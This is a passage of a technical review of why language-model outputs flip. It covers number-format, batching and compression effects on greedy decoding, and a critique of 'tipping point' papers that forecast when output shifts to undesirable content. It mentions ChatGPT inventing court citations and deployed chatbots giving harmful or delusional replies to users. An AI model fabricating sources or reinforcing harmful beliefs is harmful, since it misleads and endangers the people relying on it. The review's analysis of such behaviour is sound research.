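where t runs over all possible first tokens. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question with "Yes" 40% of the time, "No" 30% and "The" 30%. If it never changes its mind after "Yes" or "No", but 90% of answers that begin with "The" go on to mean no, then 57% of its answers mean no. The first-token gap between "Yes" and "No" favours yes, and greedy decoding begins with "Yes".

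Some first tokens do not clearly belong to any one category. "On" is a word in both English and French, and the first piece of a long animal name may also begin the name of a very different animal. Leaving these tokens out makes the category gap easier to define but less complete. Even an unambiguous first token can begin an answer that later reverses itself, because the model computes a new final state after every token.

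A forced choice among letters removes much of this uncertainty because the letter is the answer. Zhang and colleagues note that open-ended answers would need a different analysis. The tipping-point papers attempt one by replacing sets of tokens with basins. Each basin is the average internal vector of sample phrases with similar meanings. In the animal lists, the model can switch at every new item, so a direction that predicts the next item may not predict the rest of the list.

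## Small margins and changed choices

Steering deliberately makes large changes to a model's internal state, but much smaller changes can also alter what the model writes. Operators often cause these unintentionally when they store the weights in another number format, process more prompts at once, or replace the model with a compressed copy. Most logits then move only slightly, so the output changes mainly where the highest logits were already close.

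### The exact condition for a flip

Suppose token a has the highest logit in one run, and in a second run the logit of each token t differs by δ_t. The second run chooses a different token exactly when some rival b satisfies

δ_b − δ_a > z_a − z_b

For the choice to change, a rival token has to gain on the leader by more than the gap that separated them. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) prove this in two lines of algebra in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, leaving exact ties aside. If the two runs differ only in the final state, by Δu, the left side of the inequality equals (w_b − w_a) · Δu, which gives the distance to a tie in another form.

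The top token changes only if another token's logit gains more on it than the gap between them, so a shift shared by all the logits has no effect. Suppose the logits are 2.8 for "cup", 2.6 for "glass" and 2.4 for "saucer". If they rise by 0.5, 0.6 and 0.55, each moves by more than twice the 0.2 margin between the top two, but "cup" stays first because "glass" gains only 0.1 on it. If "cup" instead falls by 0.1 while "glass" rises by 0.05 and "saucer" by 0.35, "glass" gains only 0.15 on "cup", but "saucer" gains 0.45, which exceeds its gap of 0.4 and moves it from third place to first. The top token cannot change if every logit moves by less than half the margin, because the top logit's fall and another's rise then add up to less than the margin.

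### How often to expect one

Write g for the margin and Δg for its change. The runner-up overtakes the leader when Δg is below −g. Suppose first that every margin changes by the same amount c, upwards at half the positions in a text and downwards at the other half. Only positions where the margin shrinks can flip, and of those only the ones whose margin was below c. Let ρ(0) be the density of margins at zero, meaning the share of positions per unit of margin just above zero. A share ρ(0) × c of all positions then has a margin below c, and half of these flip. Averaging over changes of different sizes gives

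flip rate ≈ ½ × ρ(0) × mean of |Δg|

The formula comes from Felicio (2026), *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*. It assumes that margins shrink as often as they grow, that the size of the change does not depend on the margin, and that the changes are small enough for the density to stay near its value at zero. It does not account for exact ties or cases like "saucer".

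ρ(0) equals the constant α in Mabrok's law for how often the margin is small, provided both are measured over positions in ordinary text. Brett estimates α at 0.762 for Qwen3.5-4B-Base. At that value, a mean change of 0.02 in the margin would alter the chosen token at about 0.8% of positions.

Felicio checked the assumptions on altered copies of many models. In the median copy, 50.4% of the small margins shrank. On five collections of text, the measured flip rate was 0.93 to 1.09 times the formula's value. The runner-up became the new winner in about 87% of flips. The formula cannot predict flips from the original model alone, because measuring how far the margins move requires running the altered copy.

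### Changing the number format

The same model often runs in bfloat16 on one machine and in FP16 on another. Both formats use 16 bits per number. FP16 has three more binary digits of precision, so neighbouring values are eight times closer together, but it covers a smaller range of magnitudes.

Du and colleagues compared the outputs of greedy decoding in the two formats. Repeating a run in the same format always gave identical text. Switching formats changed the text for 49–100% of prompts in six models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. The lowest figure is for Mistral-7B on GSM8K school maths problems. The highest is for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model built on Qwen, and it may have a separate cause, because models of this kind sometimes produced invalid numbers inside their layers in FP16.

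Most of the detailed tests used TinyLlama-1.1B and 100 GSM8K problems, of which 59 produced different text. The reported median margin was about 0.00001 at the first differing token, compared with about 5.9 at comparison steps from the 41 problems with identical text. However, 30 of the 59 margins were exact ties, so the true median must be zero, and 0.00001 is probably the value used to plot ties on a logarithmic axis. Other measurements in the study give somewhat different medians because they use different steps, but the contrast is always large.

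Some contrast was inevitable, because the comparison was between steps chosen for a flip and ordinary steps. The size of the numerical error is more informative. After the last layer, the difference between the two formats' vectors had an average length of 1.02 in the problems that diverged and 1.14 in those that did not, so the flips did not come from unusually large errors.

The exact ties occur because bfloat16 rounds logits so coarsely that two different values can become equal. The software breaks each tie by a fixed rule. FP16 may be precise enough to keep the two tokens' logits distinct.

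### Repairing the last step

Du and colleagues tried several ways to make the two formats agree. The most efficient recomputes the final multiplication in 32-bit arithmetic only when the margin is below 0.001. This happened at about 1% of steps and slowed generation by less than 4%. HumanEval and MBPP in the table are sets of programming tasks.

| Method | GSM8K | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
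| No repair | 41% | 36% | 30% |
| Round logits to multiples of 0.001 | 41% | 36% | 30% |
| Recompute the final multiplication at every step | 60% | 56% | 54% |
| Recompute it only at small margins | 63% | 61% | 55% |
| Run all layers in 32-bit arithmetic, from 16-bit weights | 88% | 88% | 89% |

The percentages are the shares of TinyLlama outputs that were identical in both formats. Rounding the logits had no effect because a logit typically differs by 0.026 between the two formats, far more than the rounding step. The threshold of 0.001 is smaller than the spacing of typical bfloat16 logits, so the selective repair acts almost only on exact ties. This fits the GSM8K counts, where 30 of the diverging problems had exact ties and the repair acted on 30.

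Recomputing only the top two logits worked as well as recomputing all 32,000. The third-ranked token's logit was typically about 0.5 below the second's, so a difference of a few hundredths could not close the gap. A flip like the one to "saucer" needs a larger disturbance.

The repair fixed 22 of the 30 problems it acted on. In the other 29 diverging problems, the margin at the first difference was above the threshold. Exact arithmetic at the last step gives both runs the same logits only if they reach the same final state, and the earlier layers have already introduced differences. Du and colleagues estimate that the final multiplication causes about 97.6% of the discrepancy in the logits, but one of their own experiments suggests that the layers matter more than this estimate implies. For 34 problems, they ran the model in bfloat16 and replaced the vector after the final normalisation with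 the one from the FP16 run. The bfloat16 readout then chose the FP16 token in 71% of cases, so differences already present in the state were enough to change most of these choices.

A test with 8-bit numbers separates the two sources of disagreement, the layers and the readout, more cleanly. The repair made every TinyLlama output agree when the layers were identical and only the readout's format differed, but it raised agreement by only one percentage point when one run used 8-bit numbers in every layer.

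### Processing more prompts at once

Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. Just above 1, neighbouring FP16 values are about 0.00098 apart. Adding 0.0004 to 1 twice gives 1, because each result rounds back down to 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0008, and 1.0008 rounds up to 1.00098. The order in which a graphics processor adds numbers depends partly on the shape of the calculation, which depends on how many prompts it processes together. A prompt can therefore get slightly different logits when it shares a batch with others.

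*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compares Qwen2.5-0.5B's top tokens in FP16 when the same sequences are run one at a time and in batches of 32. The top token differed at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%). Running each sequence alone a second time changed no top tokens. All 62 changes occurred at steps where the margin was below 0.05. These made up 4.3% of all steps, and the top token stayed the same at more than 95% of them.

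These counts allow a rough check of the flip-rate formula. The lowest group implies a margin density of about 0.86 near zero, close to Brett's figure for a different Qwen model. About half of the changes in the margin were exactly zero, and the smallest of the rest was 0.0078. Together with the reported spread, this puts the mean size of the changes between 0.004 and 0.0075, so the formula predicts a flip rate between 0.17% and 0.32%. The measured rate was 0.19% in this run and 0.14% in another. The formula also predicts that flips increase in proportion to the size of the changes. Bfloat16 makes the changes eight times larger than FP16 does, and there were 320 flips with bfloat16, 45 with FP16 and none with 32-bit arithmetic.

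Flip rates measured this way don't transfer easily to other conditions. In an instruction-tuned version of the model, batching altered over half of the margins for sequences of 256 tokens but none for sequences of 512, so a test using only 512-token sequences would have found perfect consistency. At 384 tokens, it altered over half in batches of 8 or 16 but none in batches of 32. The software evidently happened to use the same order of additions for some combinations of batch size and sequence length.

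Batching also makes the repair of the last step less effective. Du and colleagues report that the repair raised agreement between number formats by 17 percentage points for single prompts, by 7 for batches of two or four, and not at all for batches of eight. In a single format, the final states for batches of one and eight differed by about 1.3% of their length, compared with 1.1% between the two formats, where the repair does work, so larger errors are not the obvious cause. Du and colleagues argue that batching changes the order of additions and creates a third version of the computation, so that recomputing the last step introduces new differences instead of removing old ones. They did not test this directly, and in their list of limitations they still blame errors from the layers.

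### Training for wider margins

The formula suggests two ways to reduce flips: make the disturbances smaller, or make small margins rarer. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried the second by adding a penalty to the training loss,

max(0, m − margin)

The penalty is zero once the margin reaches the target m and grows as the margin falls below it. They set m to twice the 99.9th percentile of the changes in the margin that batching caused. They doubled it because the leader could fall by that amount while the runner-up rose by it, but a change in the margin already includes both movements. The doubled target still gave the best trade-off in their experiments.

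The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with and without the penalty. The penalty reduced the number of flips from 197 to 128 and the share of answers that changed with batch size from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy also fell, from 35.94% to 33.06%. The remaining flips had the same median margin as before, 0.125, because training had made near-ties rarer without changing the arithmetic that disturbs them. Very wide margins also became narrower. The benefit did not extend to programming tasks, and the researchers trained only models with up to about half a billion parameters.

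### Compressed models and two measures of change

Compression disturbs a model more than rounding does. Common methods are storing weights with fewer bits, setting some weights to zero and removing whole layers. Engineers usually report how much the compressed model's probabilities differ from the original's. Felicio asked how well such figures indicate how many choices changed.

The study compares two measures. If p_t and p′_t are a token's probabilities before and after the change, total variation is

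TV = ½ Σ_t |p_t − p′_t|

Total variation is the amount of probability that moves from some tokens to others. Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which Xu also used, is the sum of p_t log(p_t / p′_t) over all tokens. Suppose "cup" falls from 50% to 46% and "glass" rises from 45% to 49%. Total variation is 0.04 and KL is about 0.0034. Doubling the shift doubles total variation to 0.08 but quadruples KL to about 0.0135.

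Felicio made 802 altered copies of 19 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using nine methods, including ordinary compression and random noise. Each copy and its original were given the same text, so a different choice at one position could not affect the next. The flip rate divided by the average total variation had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of copies. So if an average of 4% of the probability moves, about 4% of the top tokens change.

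Flips should be compared with the square root of KL, because a small disturbance moves the margin in proportion to its size, while KL grows with the square of that size. For one model on one collection of text, the number of flips closely followed the square root of KL. But the number of flips per unit of that square root varied about fourfold between models and collections.

Averaging causes most of this variation. Suppose one text has a KL of 0.01 at each of 100 tokens, and another has a KL of 1 at one token and zero at the other 99. Both average 0.01, and the square root of that average is 0.1. Taking the root at each token before averaging gives 0.1 for the first text and 0.01 for the second, which has far fewer tokens where the choice could flip. GSM8K answers resemble the second text, with many nearly certain tokens and a few doubtful ones, while ordinary prose is closer to the first.

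This matters when engineers compare published figures. Felicio looked at pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. Across different models and texts, the copy with more flips had the lower KL in 10.8% of pairs and the lower total variation in only 1.3%. For the same model and text, it had the lower KL in just 0.2% of pairs.

### Why flips and total variation are nearly equal

When only two tokens compete, a small change in the margin moves a probability of about p_a × p_b × |Δg|. The product p_a × p_b is ¼ at a tie and falls towards zero as the margin widens. The area under this curve, from a margin of zero to infinity, is exactly ½. If margins are equally common at every size that matters, average total variation is therefore

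½ × ρ(0) × mean of |Δg|

which is the flip-rate formula again. The two quantities come from different positions, however. A flip needs a very small margin, while positions with moderate margins contribute to total variation without flipping.

Real text differs from this simple case in two ways. Very small margins are more common than wider ones, which lowers total variation relative to flips. Tokens outside the top two also gain and lose probability, which raises it. Felicio found that these effects largely cancel, because text with many plausible next words shows both.

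The cancellation is not guaranteed. The only guarantee is that when the top token changes, total variation at that position is at least half the difference between the top two probabilities. This is because the probability lost by the old top token and the probability gained by the new one must together cover that difference, and neither can exceed total variation. This rule allows far more flips than occur, and the copies typically reached only 16% of the resulting limit. The near-equality is an observed regularity and might fail for changes Felicio did not test, such as fine-tuning.

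Felicio also wrote down predictions before collecting new data. The first test used Python code and eight of the original models. The ratio of flips to total variation held in all eight, at 0.98 to 1.05, although the range that counted as success was wide. The square-root pattern held too. Three other predictions about KL failed in at least half of the models. One of these, that all compression methods would share a single curve, failed in all eight. However, it was stricter than the study's main claim and would also have failed on most of the original data.

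The second test used three new models and included compression software from actual deployments. With this software, the ratio stayed in the expected range in 37 of 38 cases. But on code, the median ratio over all versions fell to 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo and 0.987 for Granite, below the registered minimum of 0.99. When Felicio used the ratio from one collection of text to predict flips in another, the median error for Mistral-Nemo was 15.6%, above the registered limit of 10%. Using KL instead gave an error of 51.8%. The test of one 8-bit format failed because 10 of 12 runs produced invalid logits.

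### What one flip does to the rest of the text

In ordinary generation, a discrepancy of a few hundredths in a logit can lead one run to write "cup" and the other "glass". Every later step then depends on different text in each run, so we can no longer use the first run's margins to predict what the second will write. The two runs may happen to choose the same words again, but nothing forces them to.

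Of the 59 TinyLlama answers that Du and colleagues found to diverge between number formats, 24 differed in length. The mean difference was 34 tokens and the largest was 236, with a limit of 256 tokens per answer.

Even a low flip rate adds up over a long answer. If each token had an independent 0.5% chance of a flip, 57% of 170-token answers and 92% of 500-token answers would diverge. But when TinyLlama's answers averaged about 600 tokens on harder maths problems, instead of roughly 170, the share that diverged went from 59% to 56%. If each token carried the same risk, it should have risen to about 96%. There were only 50 of the harder problems, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap, so some prompts or stretches of text must be much more prone to flips than others.

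Different text can still produce the same result. On the HumanEval programming tasks, Qwen2.5-3B wrote identical text in bfloat16 and FP16 for 26.2% of problems, but the programs agreed on whether they passed the tests for 97.6%. The same model was less stable on GSM8K. It answered 27 of 100 problems correctly in bfloat16 and 28 in FP16, but 9 were correct only in bfloat16 and 10 only in FP16, so 19 results changed even though the scores were nearly equal.

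The number of flips is therefore a poor guide to their effect on accuracy. Felicio compared two ways of removing weights from Gemma-3-4B that produced the same KL on GSM8K and nearly the same flip rate. One reduced accuracy by 33.3 percentage points, while the other raised it by 4.8.

### Changing the words of the input

A wide margin protects a choice from rounding, which hardly moves the final state, but not from a change in the prompt. A model may complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" by a margin of 10, but "Madrid" should become the top choice when "Spain" replaces "France". The original margin measures how far the original state was from a tie and doesn't limit how far a new word can move that state.

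Typing errors fall between these two cases, since they change the input but usually not its meaning. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested six Qwen3 and Gemma-3 models on 3,360 French multiple-choice questions. They removed apostrophes or accents, or replaced letters with ones from neighbouring keys. Editing about 2.5–5% of the words changed the models' answers on 3.2–7.7% of questions, and editing 5–10% changed them on 4.5–11.5%.

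The researchers then sorted the questions each model had originally answered correctly into four equal groups by margin. Their margin is the difference in probability between the two most likely answers, not a gap between logits over the whole vocabulary. In every model, the group with the smallest margins accounted for most of the changes from right to wrong, with 73–97% of them in the lighter version and 63–94% in the heavier one.

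A small margin still indicates which answers are at risk when edits to the input barely change its meaning, but it becomes less reliable as the edits get heavier. With the heavier edits, more than a third of the answers that Gemma-3-4B changed from right to wrong were outside the lowest-margin group.

The edits also moved some answers much further than rounding usually does. Yu and colleagues measured how much the correct answer's lead, in average log probability per token, fell after each edit. The average fall was only 0.06 to 0.22 over all questions, but 0.8 to 3.8 among answers that changed from right to wrong. Larger falls are expected in that group, because an answer changes only if it loses its whole lead. Even so, these falls are far larger than the 0.026 by which changing TinyLlama's number format typically moves a logit.

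## Forecasting a switch during generation

A model's output can also switch without outside disturbance, because every token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. An answer may start correct and turn wrong or harmful partway through, even with a fixed prompt and greedy decoding. Neil Johnson, a physics professor at George Washington University, and Frank Yingjie Huo, a doctoral student there, have tried to forecast such switches in a series of papers since April 2025.

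Their theory groups outputs into basins, which are classes of phrases or sentences with similar meaning, and gives each basin one vector. B stands for desirable output and D for undesirable output. For the question "Is the Earth flat?", B covers phrases such as "The Earth is round" and D covers phrases such as "The Earth is flat". If C is a vector for the conversation so far, the theory tracks

x = C · (D − B)

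A positive x favours D and a negative x favours B. The expression has the same form as the exact gap between two tokens, except that D − B replaces the contrast direction.

### The one-head formula

*Capturing AI's Attention* (Huo and Johnson, 2025) analysed a single attention head with methods from physics. *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2025) then derived a formula for when such a head switches. The model has no normalisation, feed-forward layers or positional information, and its learned matrices leave every vector unchanged. It treats each piece of A-, B- or D-type content as one token.

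Suppose the prompt is a single neutral item A and the head has already output B n times. The latest item is a B, so the head takes the dot product of B with every item in the history and exponentiates it. The prompt gets a weight of exp(B·A) and each earlier output gets exp(B·B). Dividing by the total gives the weighted average

c = [exp(B·A) A + n exp(B·B) B] / [exp(B·A) + n exp(B·B)]

The head outputs whichever basin has the largest dot product with c. B and D tie when c · (D − B) = 0. The denominator is positive and doesn't affect the tie, which leaves

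exp(B·A) A·(D − B) + n exp(B·B) B·(D − B) = 0

Solving for n gives the tipping point:

n* = [A·(D − B) / B·(B − D)] exp(B·(A − B))

The head outputs B n* times, rounded up to a whole number, before the first D. The prompt's push towards B stays the same size, while each new B can add a push towards D.

Two signs determine what happens:

| A·(D − B) | B·(D − B) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Either | D from the start |
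| Negative | Positive | B for n* outputs, then D |
| Negative | Negative | B without end |

These signs need to be checked before the formula is used. n* can be negative either when D wins at once or when it never wins, and it can also be positive when D wins at once.

The delayed case, where the head switches from B to D after a run of Bs, needs B·D to be larger than B·B. This requires D to be a longer vector than B, much as "bowl" could beat "cup" earlier despite a lower cosine. The same inequality also makes D·D larger than B·D, so each D the head outputs strengthens the push towards more D.

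For a longer prompt, the formula adds up the contributions of all its items P:

n* = Σ exp(P·B) P·(B − D) / [exp(B·B) B·(D − B)]

An item at right angles to both B and D contributes nothing. The April 2025 paper uses this to argue that being polite to a chatbot makes no difference, because words such as "please" should be roughly at right angles to the substance of an answer. But Johnson and Huo (2025), in *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations*, give politeness as an example of content that lies in the same plane as B and D and so affects the switch. The algebra allows both, so whether politeness matters depends on where a real model's vectors lie.

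### A worked example

Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, apply the one-head model to a lawyer who asks an AI to draft a court brief. They based the scenario on *Mata v. Avianca*, a case in which lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. A stands for neutral facts, B for sound legal reasoning and D for fabricated law. A fourth type is the difficult legal question in the prompt. The paper labels it C, but here it is Q, because C already stands for the conversation. The researchers chose these vectors for illustration:

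- A = (0.4, −0.3)
- B = (0.8, 0)
- Q = (−0.2, −0.2)
- D = (0.9, 0.5)

The prompt is AQQA. Its last item is A, so the head weights each A by exp(A·A) = exp(0.25) = 1.284 and each Q by exp(A·Q) = exp(−0.02) = 0.980. The two As get 56.7% of the attention and the two Qs get 43.3%. The weighted average is (0.140, −0.257), and its dot product is 0.133 with A, 0.112 with B, 0.023 with Q and −0.002 with D. The head therefore outputs A, which in the scenario means restating the facts.

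With that extra A in the history, A again beats B, 0.1589 to 0.1581. After the second extra A, B wins, 0.187 to 0.175, and the legal reasoning begins.

From then on the latest item is a B. Each of the four As has a weight of exp(0.32) = 1.377, each Q has exp(−0.16) = 0.852, and each B has exp(0.64) = 1.896. D − B is (0.1, 0.5), and its dot product is −0.11 with A, −0.12 with Q and 0.08 with B. Before division by the total weight, the As and Qs together contribute

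4 × 1.377 × (−0.11) + 2 × 0.852 × (−0.12) = −0.810

and each B contributes 1.896 × 0.08 = 0.152. It takes 0.810 / 0.152 = 5.34 Bs to reach a tie, so D should follow the sixth B. Computing x directly after each output gives the same answer:

| Bs so far | x |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.072 |
| 2 | −0.046 |
| 3 | −0.028 |
| 4 | −0.014 |
| 5 | −0.003 |
| 6 | 0.005 |

The simplified formula in the paper's appendix doesn't fit this example because it assumes that Q is perpendicular to the plane containing A, B and D, whereas here Q lies in that plane. With four As, it would give four Bs instead of six. The general formula correctly gives six if it includes the two As that the head added, but it would also give four if it used only the original prompt.

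With the vectors Restrepo and colleagues use, the difficult question Q delays the switch from B to D, because Q·(D − B) is negative. They mistakenly blame Q for the fabrication and call it the main destabilising element. Without the two Qs, the prompt is just AA, and the head outputs B twice and then D. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, use the same vectors and correctly describe adding content that points away from D as a way to postpone tipping. When they change Q to (0.2, 0.2), which points towards D, the head outputs B only once before it switches.

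The researchers also found that earlier questions could change how GPT-2 answered later ones. According to Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*, the answers were desirable when "Are vaccines bad?" came first in a series of questions, but worrying when it came last. The formula only partly explains these order effects, because a sum is the same in any order. Order can still affect the head's first choice and the answers the model adds between questions. A real model also has positional information, which the formula omits.

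### From one head to many layers

Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, extend the formula to any number of layers. Each layer has one attention head, still without normalisation, feed-forward parts or learned matrices. It adds to each position's vector a weighted average of the vectors at that position and all earlier ones. The weights in an average sum to 1, so the total weight in each position's vector doubles at every layer. If the history is one A followed by Bs, the vector after t layers is

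r = 2^t [λA + (1 − λ)B]

where λ is the prompt's share. Setting r · (D − B) to zero gives the share at which B and D tie:

λ* = B·(D − B) / [(B − A)·(D − B)]

The output switches when λ falls below λ*. With the vectors from the legal example, λ* is 0.08 / 0.19, or 42.11%. When the prompt is A, a single head gives A a share of 42.07% after one B. This is below λ*, so D comes next. The one-head formula assumes a single layer that passes on only the weighted average, without the usual copy of its input.

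In this model, more layers usually delay the switch because each layer mixes in vectors from earlier positions, which tend to contain more of the prompt. The delay eventually levels off, because the vectors grow so long that each position attends almost entirely to itself. Huo and Johnson report that about five layers determine the result in stacks of up to 20.

The threshold is exact for this simplified network, but a trained network's states don't stay on the line between A and B, because its learned matrices rotate and stretch the vectors and its feed-forward layers add new ones. Normalisation also prevents the growth in vector length that concentrates attention in the simplified network. Huo and Johnson argue that trained networks reach the same concentrated attention by other means.

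Their evidence for this comes from GPT-2. They measured how widely each layer spread its attention across 360 prompts, then forced one layer at a time to let each position attend only to itself. This changed the model's repetition patterns least in layers where attention was already concentrated. GPT-2 also fell into repetition after they removed its normalisation and feed-forward parts. These experiments support the claim that attention alone can produce repetition loops, but they don't test whether attention moves text from a desirable meaning to an undesirable one.

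### Measuring x in a real model

Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, apply the theory to a real model by averaging the residual stream over every position in the conversation to get C. They write six sample phrases for each basin and average their vectors in the same way to get B and D. The tests use the penultimate layer. Once the basin vectors exist, checking x takes only a few dot products per token, so monitoring a model this way would take little compute if the method worked.

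C averages over positions, whereas the model's own readout uses only the last one, and this is the clearest difference between them. In a 100-token conversation, the last position has a weight of 1% in C, so the model's top token can change from one step to the next even if C barely changes. Johnson and Huo justify the average by arguing that meaning arises from groups of words. Averaging is reasonable for identifying what a passage is about, but it means that x doesn't determine the next token.

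B and D are also averages of internal states, whereas the exact gap between tokens or categories depends on unembedding vectors. Another layer and the final normalisation come between the penultimate layer and the readout, so x can be zero without any actual outputs being tied.

There is a problem with the zero point itself. In the delayed case B·(D − B) is positive, so a conversation whose vector equals B, the average of the desirable phrases, has a positive x and counts as undesirable. In the legal example, x would be 0.08. The theory interprets this as an instability of B, but in a real model it could simply mean that zero is the wrong threshold. A rule that chose the nearer basin would put the boundary at

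x = (‖D‖² − ‖B‖²) / 2

which is 0.21 in the legal example and would classify B correctly.

A component that all of a model's states share would shift x by the same amount for every prompt. Testing unrelated prompts against the same two basins would show how large this shift is. The control question in the papers, "What is the capital of France?", doesn't show this because it is tested against different basins, those for Paris and London.

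The researchers acknowledge that negation causes errors. "The Earth is not flat" shares most of its words with "The Earth is flat", so its average vector is close to D although its meaning belongs in B.

### Immediate or delayed switches

In their main test, Johnson and Huo checked whether the theory can distinguish an immediate switch from a delayed one. They ran three prompts ("Is the Earth flat?", "Are vaccines dangerous?" and "Is it fun to hurt people?") on two GPT-2 models, three Pythia models and two OPT models from Meta, with 124 million to 12 billion parameters. The prediction was correct in 19 of 21 cases. *Simple Math Formula Predicts When AI Chatbots Will Go Rogue*, in Homeland Security News Wire, reports 18 out of 19, which matches the researchers' count excluding two cases close to the boundary.

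These scores cover only the class of switch, so they don't show that the model produced the predicted number of Bs. They also overstate how well the theory predicts switches, because under the February 2026 paper's definitions, a prediction of an immediate switch is always correct, whatever the model writes. The researchers let the model write one token and computed the new average vector, C₁. If C₁·D was at least as large as C₁·B, they predicted an immediate switch. Otherwise they applied the formula. They recorded the observed switch at the first step where the same inequality held, and counted it as immediate if that was step one.

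The February paper tested six of the seven models, which gives 18 cases. Johnson and Huo report that their formula was right in 16 of them, and that always predicting an immediate switch would have been right in 13. The definitions guarantee that the formula is right in those 13, so it could have failed in only the other five, and it was right in three of them.

The May paper reports that getting 19 of 21 cases right by chance would be very unlikely (p = 0.00011), but that p-value assumes a 50% chance of being right each time. In the six-model version, the simple rule was right 72% of the time. A method with that success rate would get at least 16 of 18 cases right about 9% of the time, even if all the cases were independent.

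The results are not independent, because every model was tested with the same three prompts and the same basin phrases, and models from one family have similar designs and training data. Resampling the six phrases in each basin gave intervals for x that included zero in many cases. Johnson and Huo rely instead on x being positive in all six models for the flat-Earth and vaccine prompts, but a shift common to all prompts could also produce that agreement.

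Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts from good to bad*, report that the formula was right in 94% of unambiguous cases across six models. This matches the February paper's score of 15 of 16, and the July paper repeats the score of 19 of 21. The papers appear to report overlapping versions of one experiment, so their scores don't count as separate confirmations.

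### Checking the sentences themselves

In a separate audit of the models' output, the researchers generated 300 tokens from each of the six smaller models on each of four prompts, including the control, and split the text into 704 sentences. Claude, Anthropic's language model, classified each sentence as B or D, and classification by hand gave the same result every time. In 16 of the 18 cases from the three test prompts, the audit's result matched the geometric measure on whether D occurred. In the other two, the measure indicated D but every sentence was classified as B. Both errors involved negation.

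This is better evidence than the timing test because it depends on the meaning of the text. But the audit counted a sentence as D if it was wrong, off-topic, harmful or degenerate (for instance, repetitive or meaningless). Small models without safety training often drift or repeat themselves under greedy decoding, so D sentences are common. The geometric measure missed none of the answers containing D. If the two errors were the only answers without a D sentence, predicting "D" every time would also have scored 16 out of 18. A harder test would include many answers that stay acceptable throughout.

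### How x grows through Pythia-12B

Johnson and Huo also followed x through the layers of Pythia-12B. For the flat-Earth prompt, x was close to zero at the input and slightly negative in the first few layers. It then rose steadily to 405 times its early value by layer 35. Across the three test prompts, x grew 327 to 405 times, compared with 25 times for the question about France. The PNAS Nexus paper, *Simple picture*, reports growth of up to 617 times in the models it tested.

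The researchers conclude that the model would have given the desirable answer if it had stopped at layer 2, and that the later layers created the shift towards D. As with the lenses, a change of sign at an early layer doesn't show what the model would output there. The growth factor is also hard to interpret, because x depends on the lengths of both C and D − B. If each became 20 times as long and the angle between them stayed the same, x would grow 400-fold. Dividing by an early value close to zero makes the ratio even larger and very sensitive to the choice of starting layer.

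The smaller increase for the control question suggests that general growth in vector length isn't the whole explanation. But that question also has different basins, and one control can't show whether contested questions as a group behave differently from factual ones. Huo and Johnson say the July paper's supplement separates the growth in length from the changes in angle and in the distance between basins.

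To study how the basins form, they ran 65 tokens through Pythia-12B together: five from the prompt, 31 from B phrases and 29 from D phrases. They linked any two tokens whose vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 and measured the share of tokens in the largest linked group:

| Layer | Share of tokens in the largest group |
|---|---|
| 0 | 18.5% |
| 1 | 96.9% |
| 8 | 47.7% |
| 17–28 | 100% |
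| 35 | 23.1% |

Johnson and Huo compare this to the way groups of animals merge and split, which physicists call fusion and fission. During the plateau, all the tokens formed one group, but the distance between B and D grew from 59% to 81% of its maximum. They interpret the plateau as the stage where the model holds both answers together and builds the difference between them.

The plateau may simply reflect the two extreme coordinates that Belrose and colleagues found in this model. If a few coordinates are very large in every vector, all the vectors point in nearly the same direction, even if their other coordinates differ in important ways. The plateau also appears at other cosine thresholds, but changing the threshold doesn't remove such coordinates. Repeating the analysis without the two extreme coordinates would show whether the plateau has anything to do with meaning.

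### A block with nearly fixed weights

The researchers also tested whether the switch still occurs in a full transformer block with ten attention heads, normalisation and a feed-forward part. They gave the block the toy vectors, copied into 30 dimensions, and tried 50 random sets of weights. Every set produced D within 12 steps, 40 of them at step 5. The average was step 5.1, compared with step 4 for the simple head.

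The paper describes the attention weights as random, but the methods section shows that they were the toy model's fixed weights with a little noise added. Where a fixed weight was 1, the noise typically changed it by about 0.009. Each head therefore did almost the same calculation as the simple head. The test shows that a switch can still happen after adding the missing parts and a little noise, but not that the mechanism survives in a trained model, whose attention weights are very different.

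A separate experiment raised the sampling temperature. The theory approximates the movement of x from one output to the next as

x_(n+1) = x_n + k x_n (1 − ρ x_n) + noise

where k sets the strength of the push and ρ limits its growth. Equations like this can produce steady states, cycles or irregular motion. The researchers grouped generated sentences by the short strings of characters they shared and classified the resulting patterns. On a flat-Earth prompt, Pythia-12B went from repetition to increasingly irregular text as the temperature rose. Llama-3.1-70B became irregular, settled back into repetition at temperatures of about 0.3 to 0.4, and became irregular again. This is compatible with the equation, but the researchers didn't calculate in advance the temperatures at which the changes should occur. Sampling would tend to make text less repetitive in any case, so only the return to repetition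 in Llama is distinctive, and it rests on one kind of prompt.

### Conversations with deployed chatbots

The largest data set consists of real conversations between chatbots and 19 people who reported psychological harm. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere had labelled the messages for signs of delusional or harmful exchanges. Johnson and Huo analysed 207,443 chatbot messages from 3,278 of these conversations to find out what predicts a D-type reply:

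| Predictor | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of earlier content labelled D | 4.73 | 3.48–6.42 |
| User's previous message labelled D | 2.70 | 1.75–4.18 |
| Length of the conversation so far | 1.04 | 0.92–1.17 |

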